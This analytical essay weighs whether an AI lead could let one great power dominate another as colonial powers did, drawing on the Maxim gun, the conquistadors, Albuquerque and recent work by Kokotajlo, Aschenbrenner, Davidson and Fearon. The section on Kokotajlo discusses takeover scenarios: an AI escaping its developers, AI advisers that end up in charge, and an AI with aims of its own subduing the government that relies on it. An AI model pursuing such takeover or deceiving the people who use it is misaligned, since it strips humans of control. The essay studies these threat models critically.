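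The Second Boer War cost Britain over £200 million, more than eighty times as much as the reconquest of Sudan, and did not settle who would govern. In 1910 Louis Botha, who had commanded the Boers at Colenso, became the first prime minister of a united, largely self-governing South Africa within the British Empire.

On the Western Front in the First World War, both sides had Maxim-type machine guns and governments that could keep them supplied. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British Army suffered more than 57,000 casualties, including over 19,000 dead. German machine-gunners and artillery caused most of them. The British also had plenty of machine guns, but these were much more useful to men firing from trenches than to men walking towards them. From late 1914 until the spring of 1918, few offensives moved the line more than a few miles.

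The Maxim therefore gave its owner an advantage mainly when the other side lacked it and had to attack. Once both sides had machine guns, attacking became much deadlier for both, and neither gained an advantage. The Allies won in 1918 through some combination of better artillery methods, tanks, the blockade of Germany and the arrival of American troops. Historians disagree about how much each mattered, but neither side could have won with machine guns alone.

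### Risings after the victory

The Company defeated the Ndebele in 1893 but faced a major rising less than three years later. It had seized much of their land and cattle and forced people to work for it, and drought and cattle plague then made things worse. At the end of 1895 the Company sent most of its police on a failed raid into the Transvaal. The Ndebele rose in March 1896, and many of the Company's African police joined them with their rifles. The Shona, to the north-east, rose in June. Together the two peoples killed more than 240 settlers.

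This time the Ndebele did not charge the Maxims. More than 10,000 gathered near Bulawayo but never seriously tried to storm it. After relief columns arrived, many withdrew into the Matobo Hills, where caves and boulders gave them cover. MacDonald notes that defenders often moved to rough country to cancel an invader's advantage in firepower. Rhodes ended the war in Matabeleland by going into the hills to negotiate, and the Company gave some chiefs salaried official posts. The Company did not defeat the Shona until 1897. White settlers then held power until about 1980, so the conquest did lead to lasting rule, but only after a second war and a political bargain.

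The Dutch found it much harder to hold Aceh, a sultanate at the northern end of Sumatra. Their first expedition, in 1873, failed within weeks, and its commander was killed. A larger one took the sultan's palace in January 1874, and the Dutch announced that they had annexed the country. The Acehnese kept fighting from the countryside, while cholera and other diseases killed many Dutch troops. By 1885 the Dutch had pulled back behind a ring of forts around the capital, where they stayed for about a decade.

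The Dutch also armed Teuku Umar, an Acehnese leader who fought for them for several years, then changed sides in 1896, taking about 800 rifles and 25,000 cartridges with him. After that the Dutch relied more on small patrols, mostly Javanese and Ambonese soldiers with carbines and swords, who could follow guerrillas into the forest. The patrols were brutal and effective. The sultan surrendered in 1903, but some resistance continued for decades, and the usual estimates imply that about 100,000 people had died by 1914. The Dutch left when Japan invaded in 1942 and never regained control of Aceh.

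The Dutch had better weapons than the Acehnese from the start, so a technology gap can't explain why the Dutch did so much better after 1896. Their change in tactics seems more important, along with a government that was now willing to keep paying for the war.

### Why governments began to lose more often

Two studies suggest that holding conquered territory has become harder since then. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, counted 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments won about 81 percent of those before the First World War and about 40 percent of those after it. Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2005), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, looked at about 200 wars between a strong side and a much weaker one.

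| Period | Wars won by the strong side |
|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 88% |
| 1850–99 | 80% |
| 1900–49 | 65% |
| 1950–99 | 49% |

Neither study measures the technology gap. Lyall and Wilson count wars in which rebels used guerrilla methods and at least 1,000 people died in the fighting, including at least 100 on each side. Their figures therefore mostly cover attempts to keep control of a country and leave out conventional campaigns like Omdurman.

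Arreguín-Toft measures each side's strength by multiplying its number of soldiers by its population, without accounting for weapons. He halves the result for the stronger side because it usually has commitments elsewhere. He includes the war in his study if the ratio is still at least five to one. For example, a state with 200,000 soldiers and 30 million people would count as 20 times stronger than an opponent with 50,000 soldiers and 3 million people, whether that opponent had spears or Maxim guns.

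The mix of wars also changed. MacDonald points out that Arreguín-Toft combines colonial wars with civil wars and wars between states, and that Lyall and Wilson include many colonial wars without focusing on them. Suppose that in two periods, governments beat 85 percent of isolated rebel groups but only 35 percent of those with foreign backing. If 90 out of 100 groups are isolated in the first period and only 10 in the second, the overall success rate falls from 80 percent to 40 percent, even though governments have become no worse at fighting either kind of rebel.

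Lyall and Wilson blame the decline mainly on mechanized armies. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched on foot and bought or took food from local people, so they learned who lived where and who supported the rebels. Soldiers in vehicles get their supplies from bases, so they know less about the population and are more likely to punish the wrong people. Lyall and Wilson found that governments with more vehicles per soldier did worse. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04 and argued that the one with fewer vehicles did better. But the divisions were in different areas with different politics, and mechanized armies became common in the same decades as mass nationalism and foreign aid to rebels.

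Arreguín-Toft argues that the strong side usually wins if both sides fight the same way, either in open battle or as guerrillas, and does much worse if they fight differently. This fits the contrast between Omdurman, where the Khalifa attacked in the open, and the early years in Aceh, where the Dutch held forts against guerrillas. But the effect of strategy is hard to isolate because each side chooses its own. Guerrillas need food, shelter and information from the population, so those who can keep up a guerrilla war may already have more popular support than those who can't.

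Rebels also became better armed. The AK-47, which Soviet factories began making in the late 1940s, fires about 600 rounds a minute, as fast as a Maxim, and one person can carry it. The Soviet Union, China and other states gave such weapons to many rebel movements. Great powers gained jets, helicopters and nuclear weapons in the same period, so their lead in heavy weapons grew even as the gap in infantry weapons narrowed.

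Algeria is good evidence for MacDonald's view that the causes were mainly political, such as the loss of collaborators and support at home. By 1960 the French army had badly weakened the rebels inside the country, but France still granted independence in 1962, because the war had divided the French public and most Algerians wanted the French to leave. The political and military explanations are hard to separate, because better-armed rebels can make a war more expensive, which affects how long voters will support it. But the Algerian rebels won independence without coming close to matching the French army's weapons.

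## The argument that a lead in AI could open a comparable gap

People who cite colonial wars in arguments about AI usually mean wars much earlier than Algeria's, in which a few hundred men brought down an empire. The best-known such argument is Kokotajlo (2020), the essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque that started the dispute with Barnett over smallpox.

### A small force with a moderate edge

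Kokotajlo was answering other AI researchers, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he understood them, they thought nobody could take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. In one version of this, which he later named "the China argument", China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than any person to do it. He offered the conquistadors as a counterexample. They had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded and kept fighting one another. In his AI Impacts essay, he described their technology and cunning as "better but not that much better" than their opponents'.

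Kokotajlo doesn't think technology was enough by itself. He imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubts that they would have taken Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. Kokotajlo concludes that the Spaniards also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. But 500 Tlaxcalans would have had tens of thousands of their own people behind them, and they might well have beaten the Mexica.

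It's also doubtful that the Spaniards' edge in the Americas was moderate. One commenter on the essay quoted a military historian who put native American armies "thousands of years behind" those of Europe and Asia, and who thought a Roman legion or a Han Chinese army would have had many of the same advantages as the Spaniards had it crossed the ocean. Kokotajlo replied that this hardly conflicted with his view, since he agreed that technology was the main factor. But if the gap was that large, Mexico and Peru are poor evidence that a moderate one is enough for conquest.

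He also denied picking only the successes, arguing that the conquistadors had few failures. But Restall judged that more Spanish expeditions failed than succeeded, which suggests that they had many.

The argument with Barnett and others led Kokotajlo to add a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He reasoned that even if disease had cut the defenders' strength by 90 percent, a small force with a moderate edge could still take a region 1,000 times its size, if not 10,000 times. He later read three long histories and withdrew the caveat. Before reading them, he had recorded his expectations in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, including an 80 percent chance that he would conclude the Aztecs had understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood Aztec ones.

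Kokotajlo was probably right that disease was not essential to everything Cortés achieved, since Cortés had won over Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived. But the caveat was about disruption in general, and both conquests depended on disruption. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war, and Cortés found neighbours who had been fighting the Mexica for decades. Kokotajlo's better defence is that wars and civil wars are common, so an invader doesn't have to wait long for one. If so, he could have kept the caveat without weakening his argument much.

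### From a rogue AI to a rival state

The essay is about an AI taking over, possibly against its makers' wishes. The argument is in some respects easier to make for a state that uses AI to defeat another state. An AI that escapes from its developers has no territory, army or tax revenue, whereas the United States and China have plenty of all three. A state would not have to win with almost nothing, as the conquistadors did.

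Deception is harder between rival governments, though. Moctezuma and Atahualpa both let the Spaniards come close because they misjudged what the Spaniards would do. An AI might get the same opportunity, because people would already be using it and following its advice. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers then turn out to be in charge. Rival governments don't give each other this sort of access, and they spend heavily on finding out what the other side can do. A comment under the essay gives Japan in the 1850s as an example. The Dutch warned the Japanese government in advance about Commodore Perry's American expedition, and Japan's effective ruler stayed well away from the visitors. Japan kept its independence despite a large technology gap, though the commenter thinks its unity may have mattered more than its knowledge.

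A government would also be relying on its AI's cunning. If the AI had aims of its own, the government could end up like Tlaxcala, which allied with the clever and well-armed Spanish to destroy its main enemy, the Aztecs, and then came under Spanish rule.

### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

The technology gap in the Americas was very large, so the argument that a moderate edge can be enough for conquest rests mostly on Albuquerque, whose opponents had steel, horses and guns. According to Kokotajlo, Portugal decided in 1506 to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, and Albuquerque had carried out the plan by 1513.

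The Portuguese conquest was incomplete. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (De Jesus, 2021) lists the conquests of Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. The attack on Aden, which guarded the Red Sea, failed in 1513, so merchants could still send spices to Egypt without passing a Portuguese fort.

The Portuguese had an advantage at sea. Their ships could carry heavy guns and fire them in broadsides, which is how they destroyed an Egyptian fleet at Diu in 1509. Few Asian states had navies, so their opponents were often merchants defending themselves, some in ships built without iron nails. On land they had an advantage only some of the time. In 1512, pikemen and gunners whom Albuquerque had trained in European methods won a battle outside a fort near Goa after his ships' guns had failed to damage it. But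 in 1547 about 1,800 Portuguese landed near Broach, in north-western India, to face the sultan of Gujarat and some 5,000 men with cavalry, artillery and war elephants. The sultan retreated, hoping to draw them away from their boats. The Portuguese governor saw the trap and went back to the shore, where the sultan would not attack him.

Sharman's explanation in *Myths of military revolution*, that Europeans found local allies and deferred to powerful states, fits this stand-off well. De Jesus thinks Sharman underestimates how often the Portuguese used European tactics, as at Goa, but agrees with his description of them as "capturing and defending coastal strong points in an environment of political fragmentation". Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) write in *Arms and the Asian* that 168 men could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire as Pizarro's men destroyed the Inca Empire. They write that even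 a slight military advantage was decisive, but only against "technologically isolated societies". The Portuguese advantage did not last, because Asian states soon bought, captured and copied Portuguese guns. China beat a Portuguese fleet in 1522, partly with copied cannon.

Kokotajlo replied to Barnett that all this fits his explanation, because Albuquerque's advantages were mainly naval and later Europeans with other advantages took India. He gave Plassey as an example of a victory against the odds, but most of the nawab's army stood aside by arrangement. Albuquerque's career does show that a moderate edge can win an outnumbered force a great deal, but it won him only the harbours and sea trade that ships could control. By analogy, a state with a large AI lead in hacking might do enormous damage to a rival without being able to disarm or govern it.

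### Weapons from another era

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a much larger gap than Kokotajlo does. He published his essays in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside them, so he had a financial stake in those forecasts.

Situational Awareness also uses Kokotajlo's three conquests and, like him, attributes them to better technology plus strategic and diplomatic cunning. It uses them to illustrate how whoever controlled superintelligence could overthrow the US government. Its main historical example for a contest between states, in the section *The Free World Must Prevail*, is the Gulf War of 1991, so its case for beating a rival great power does not rest on Cortés.

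His argument begins with AI research, where he estimates that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, or 100,000 times over a decade. He expects that once AI can do the researchers' jobs, a leading lab will run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, about a million times its human research effort, and make that decade of progress in one year.

Aschenbrenner estimates only a tenfold speed-up from a million times more research effort, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers, and the supply of computers would not grow a million-fold. He also accepts that discoveries get harder to make. As a rough check, he estimates that algorithms improved about 100-fold in four years while the research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If AI systems that are 100 times more efficient can do 100 times more research, and the next 100-fold improvement needs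 only ten times more research, progress can sustain itself. But this step, the most important in the argument, has weak support because it rests on a guess about staff numbers over four years.

After that, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to solve robotics, run factories and do research in every other field, so that a century of military progress takes less than a decade. That would be like an army going from horses and rifles to tanks in two years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles two years later. At ten years of progress per year, a state two years behind would face weapons twenty years ahead of its own. Aschenbrenner thinks a state with such a lead could even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. The closest colonial parallel is Omdurman, where the gap in weapons was wider than any Albuquerque faced.

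He wants the United States to offer China a deal once the American lead is clearly decisive, rather than conquer it. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for rules on safety and weapons. These aims resemble Britain's in the First Opium War more than Spain's in Mexico, and the Opium War provides the strongest evidence of a technology gap deciding a war.

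He also explains how a dictatorship could keep what it had won. Robot soldiers and police would obey one leader and watch everyone else, so nobody could organize a coup or an uprising. Colonial governments relied on local soldiers, police and chiefs, who could change sides, as many of Rhodes's African police did in 1896. If obedient machines could replace them, past empires' difficulty in holding territory would be a much weaker guide to the future.

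*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) finds that by May 2026 there was substantial support for Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure, but that most of the political changes he called for had not happened or had gone into reverse. The US government had not taken over the leading labs, and it had loosened its export controls instead of tightening security. He expected China to catch up by building faster than the United States and stealing its methods. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, partly because Chinese companies train them on American models' answers. He also expected openly released models to fall far behind, but they have not.

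His most important predictions are for dates still to come: AGI in 2027, research at ten times the present pace by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by the end of the decade. His argument depends on both how fast AI improves and how hard the leader tries to keep its lead, and so far he has been more accurate about the first than the second.

### Outgrowing everyone else

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the world without fighting, by growing until it produced nearly everything. He calls his conclusions tentative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop the leader.

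In recent history economies have grown at fairly steady percentage rates. If two countries both grow at 2 percent a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson thinks AGI and robots could change this, because a country could spend its output on building more workers, who would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. He illustrates this with the formula

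Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the country's current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose world output is 100, of which the leader produces 60, and k is 0.001. The leader starts out growing at 6 percent a year, and the rest of the world, trading as a single bloc, at 4 percent.

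| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later the formula gives the leader infinite output, so the formula can only describe growth up to some physical limit. The leader wins here because it starts with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, and the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded freely and had the same AI.

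Davidson thinks an AI lead could take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. The American share is now a quarter, and eight times that would be 200 percent, so he is presumably multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and at 8 to 3 the American share would be 73 percent. Britain started from a much smaller share and never came near half of world output, so its rise is evidence that a lead in technology can change shares quickly, but not evidence that one country can produce more than all the others combined.

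Breaking off trade would also hurt the leader, because no country makes everything it needs. Output everywhere might fall to a third of its earlier level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its own output then doubled every year, it would recover its earlier level in about 19 months. It might not have to break off trade, since the threat could be enough to get it favourable terms.

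Davidson is least sure that the leader could stop others from copying its technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might teach a German company to build robots in its existing factory, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies joined to leave authoritarian countries behind. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Members of such a bloc might hesitate, since a majority of them could later leave the others behind too.

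A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to take resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a far larger economy than anyone confined to this planet. But a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of these resources.

Davidson even considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories that can double themselves every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion of them, more than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else has. He first thought doubling that fast was unlikely soon after AGI, but later found it more plausible.

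He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) shows how far apart the two views are. It examines whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, like the one in which industrializing countries pulled away from the rest. The paper also promotes the Trump administration's AI policies, so the White House has an interest in presenting AI as a race that America can win. But the lead in investment it describes is large. Private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $50 billion in the European Union.

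The forecasts in the council's table range from a rise in GDP of about 1 percent over ten years to a rise of 45 percent. If American GDP rose by 45 percent and no other country's grew at all, American output would go from 25 to 36 percent of today's world total, while everyone else's stayed at 75 percent. The American share of world output would then rise from 25 to 33 percent, which would be a large shift in power but would leave it well short of half.

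Those forecasts all assume that AI replaces only part of human work. The council excludes AGI from its analysis, but notes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy could grow by 45 percent a year if AI could do everything people do. Davidson's argument therefore depends on AGI as much as Aschenbrenner's does.

### The premises

To conclude that a lead in AI could let one great power dominate another, as some colonial powers dominated much weaker states, one has to accept all of the following:

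1. AI becomes able to do most AI research, and progress then speeds up greatly instead of running short of computers or ideas. Nothing in the colonial wars tests this.
2. One state or alliance gets there first, and its rivals can't copy, steal or reinvent what it has until it is too late.
3. The leader can quickly turn new research into weapons, factories and forces that know how to use them.
4. The advantage extends to everything the rival could use to avoid defeat, including its nuclear weapons. Portuguese ships were no threat to the Mughal army.
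5. The AI does what the government wants, and the government can direct the company that built it.
6. The leader is willing to use its advantage, or the rival believes that it is and gives in.
7. If the aim is lasting rule and not just a favourable treaty, the leader can keep control, either through local allies or with machines that replace them.

Davidson's economic route does not need the premises about weapons. It instead requires assuming that the leader or its bloc gets more than half of world output, that it gives up profitable trade to stay ahead, and that nuclear-armed rivals do not attack as it pulls away.

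## The argument that a rival great power could not be beaten this way

An OpenAI paper on AI and international security cites Headrick on steamships and quinine but treats the beginning of the Cold War as the closest parallel to the present. The colonial wars were between very unequal states, whereas the two Cold War rivals were soon able to destroy each other. People who doubt that AI could bring a new age of conquest mostly argue that a rival like China could do things that Lobengula and the Khalifa could not.

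### Retaliation

No kingdom that Europeans conquered between 1519 and 1914 could do serious harm to the invader's own cities, so an invader risked only the army it sent and the money it spent. The Ndebele, for example, could kill Forbes's men but had no way to attack London. When Britain lost most of the men in its camp at Isandlwana, it sent more troops.

A nuclear-armed state can destroy an invader's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's population without defeating its army first. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of that of the United States and 2 percent the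 size of China's, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. The far larger American arsenal hasn't made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons either.

He compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. A government fighting for its survival will accept a very high risk. A lead in AI would therefore be least useful for outright conquest, which is what the conquistadors used their lead for.

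An AI lead might be more useful for smaller gains. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield could take marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for a lead that lets a state subdue its rivals without touching their nuclear weapons, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. Britain's demands on China in 1842 were also limited. It's hard to know whether a modern Chinese government would risk nuclear war over one island and five ports, but it would surely be less willing to do so than if a foreign army were marching on Beijing. Fearon's argument is therefore much stronger about wars of outright conquest, like Spain's in Mexico, than about wars with limited aims, like the Opium War.

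Fearon also argues that even enormous economic growth would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. This doesn't refute Davidson's argument, in which the leading country never has to invade anyone. An unconquered rival could still end up like North Korea, which has kept its government but has hardly any say in how the rest of the world runs its economy.

### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

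States protect their second-strike capability by spreading weapons among submarines, bombers and road-mobile launchers. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy practically all of these at about the same time, or stop the missiles that the survivors fired. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI might make both possible by finding every mobile launcher, making the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide, and running an effective missile defence.

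Fearon thinks this is unlikely, mainly because so many things would have to go right on the first attempt. To illustrate, the table gives the chance of destroying every target, assuming each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each target | 20 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

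Missile defence would improve these odds. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defence stops nine out of ten, a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher becomes as good as a 99.9 percent chance. With 300 launchers to destroy, the attacker would still have about a one in four chance of losing a city. The risk would be higher if submarines survived, because each usually carries a dozen missiles or more.

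In a real attack, strikes on different launchers would not succeed or fail independently. A single software fault might spare dozens of launchers, or a single breakthrough might expose them all. Fearon argues that nobody could know beforehand which would happen, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. He also cites the RAND analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining readings from a huge number of sensors into one reliable picture may be too hard for any computer, and that the defender can make it harder with decoys.

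Fearon lists many other countermeasures, several of which don't require advanced AI. A state could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country in advance, much as Ukraine had recently smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Missiles could change course at random. Governments could isolate their nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and a cyberattack that still got through would probably disable the weapons only temporarily.

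He makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of people, including generals and national leaders. He admits he has no answer to that, but objects to arguments that assume AGI has whatever power their conclusion requires. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is true, but it doesn't establish how probable the threat is.

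The more practical objection is that countermeasures take time. Aschenbrenner imagines a leader whose weapons pull twenty years ahead in two years. A rival that waited until its submarines were visible before building decoys might be too late. *The Manhattan Trap* agrees that a decisive lead requires speed, because other states could match gradual improvements. But a nuclear power can take many of Fearon's precautions now, before anyone has superintelligence, and governments already do. Fearon mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been developing at least partly because it feared American missile defences. He seems right that a well-prepared nuclear power would be extremely hard to disarm with confidence, though his argument applies less to one that has neglected its forces.

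An arms race of this kind would be dangerous even if neither side gained a usable advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to launch in a crisis.

### Copying, stealing and reinventing

Menelik could buy rifles because European states competed to sell them. A modern rival can sometimes copy a leader's AI without needing a seller. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that adversaries don't have to break into American military systems, because they can copy much of what the public versions of the underlying models do. They do this through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

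Distillation doesn't work on a model that its owner keeps secret, but a spy may still be able to steal the model. An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Strict secrecy may also drive away good researchers, and gathering the project in a few guarded places makes it easier to destroy in one attack.

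People who expect a decisive lead have two good replies. The first is that a thief's computing power limits what it can do with a stolen model. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that national power will depend on how many AI chips a country has as well as on how capable its models are, and chips are much harder to steal than files. The second is that a very fast leader would soon make the stolen model obsolete. At Aschenbrenner's rate of ten years of progress per year, a model stolen three months ago would be two and a half years' worth of progress behind.

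So diffusion is a strong objection if AI keeps improving at about its present speed, and a weaker one if it begins to improve itself much faster. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that the leader can't escape the problem by perfecting its security, which would stop rivals from keeping up through theft but give them more reason to attack.

### The war with Iran

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran offers some evidence about AI in a very unequal contest. The American military hit more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Iran had no nuclear weapons and nothing like American air power. Arquilla (2026) still judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that the air campaign failed, as he thinks earlier attempts to win wars from the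 air did.

The military analyst Paul Scharre (2026) argues in Foreign Affairs that the war was America's first experience of a new era, in which cheap drones and AI narrow the gap between the United States and weaker opponents. The United States once had long leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons. Scharre expects it to have no such lead in drones and AI, because smaller states and even armed groups can get them too. Such opponents can now strike behind American lines and, like a nuclear power but on a vastly smaller scale, do damage without first defeating the American military.

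This is good evidence that a lead in today's AI doesn't guarantee victory, even over a much weaker country, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence. The AI in this war helped people plan attacks with existing aircraft and missiles, and those who expect a decisive lead don't think planning software will provide it. The United States also didn't try to occupy Iran, so the war tested bombing more than conquest. Scharre's argument fits the AK-47 better than the Maxim gun, because a weapon that is cheap and easy to get helps the weaker side most. Whether AI remains such a weapon depends on whether its most valuable uses come from small models and cheap drones or from enormous data centres.

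### Building the weapons and learning to use them

Even a perfect weapon design still has to be manufactured and put to use. Fearon gives the example of an AGI that has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Somebody would still have to build factories and settle countless details of production, and the armed forces would then have to reorganize themselves around the drones. People with different interests and information would have to agree at each step, and no amount of intelligence would remove their disagreements. Fearon therefore suspects that the greatest military benefit would go to whichever state best reorganized its arms industry. He thinks success at this depends more on government and society than on AGI. His argument would be familiar to Hoffman and other historians of state capacity.

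The Pentagon wants to transform the American military quickly, but Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), using autonomous drones as its example, identifies eight bottlenecks. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* adds that even winning the AI race would not guarantee a military benefit unless the winner knew how to turn better AI into victory.

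Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report for RAND whose seven authors include Geist, divide the effects of AI on warfare into four contests:

1. Quantity against quality.
2. Hiding against finding.
3. Centralized against decentralized command.
4. Cyber offence against cyber defence.

They suggest that American forces use AI to support large numbers, deception, resilience against cyberattack and "mission command" (telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how). Several of these approaches would also suit a rival that was behind in AI, since it could still build many drones and hide its launchers.

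ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes one of the report's examples, in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones, according to a mathematical model from the First World War. The best-known model of that period is the square law of the English engineer Frederick Lanchester. Let A and B be the numbers of drones on the two sides, and let a and b be the rates at which one drone on each side destroys enemy drones. Then

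dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Each side loses drones faster the more enemy drones it faces. These equations imply that aA² − bB² stays constant, so a side's strength is the effectiveness of each of its drones times the square of the number of drones it has.

Suppose 300 advanced drones fight 950 cheap ones. The cheap side has 3.17 times as many, and 3.17² is about 10, so each advanced drone has to be ten times as effective for the advanced side to draw. If it is only five times as effective, the advanced side loses all 300 and about 670 of the cheap drones survive. So a drone that costs three times as much has to be nine times as effective to be worth buying.

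Colonial armies had advantages of this size. By the same formula, each of the 700 Company men at Shangani had to be 25 to 73 times as effective as each of the 3,500 to 6,000 Ndebele. The formula is a poor fit for men with spears, who can't attack from a distance, but it shows how large a gap in quality can make up for small numbers. Someone who expects a century of military progress in a few years could reasonably expect such a gap again. The leader might even have both quality and quantity, if its robots could build more robots as quickly as Davidson imagines.

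A rival could also try to fool the leader's AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are learning to change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed an enemy's systems false data, and to overload its computers with noise. They also practise noticing when their own AI is wrong.

Fearon also describes a limit on strategic genius, which bears on Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors won partly through cunning. If a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin in private, even the cleverest opponent will guess the route correctly only half the time. Nor could an AGI reliably predict whether a war will break out in a particular year, because it would need far more information than anyone has. These limits on prediction don't stop an AI from reacting within seconds once its sensors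 detect which route the general took.

If both sides had AGI, Fearon guesses it would favour the defender, since an attacker must cross open ground under accurate fire. Machine guns also favoured the defender once both sides had them. But he thinks a side that could disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own could gain a great deal, at least briefly. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously: cyberattacks have rarely decided anything important so far, largely because they require scarce experts, and AI could end that shortage.

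In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expects slow procurement and caution to delay military AI, but not for long, because falling behind a competitor will come to seem intolerable. Delays also hurt the rival, because its countermeasures need factories and trained people too. The leader's slowness therefore protects the rival only if the rival uses the time well.

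### Seeing the gap coming

Moctezuma had months to learn about the Spaniards, and Atahualpa not much longer. The United States and China have watched each other's AI programmes for years. A rival that believed it was about to become helpless could act while it was still strong.

*Superintelligence Strategy* turns this into a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence could expect others to sabotage the attempt. They might begin by spying, then have hackers or insiders secretly spoil a model's training, and then openly attack the cooling or power supply of data centres. The last steps would be missiles and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Building a large data centre underground for protection could take three to five times as long, which would give rivals more time to interfere.

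The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* support this theory less than they first seem to. Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries built large arsenals.

Rendall and colleagues are doubtful about preventive war because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over computer research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the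 world's advanced chips and China claims it.

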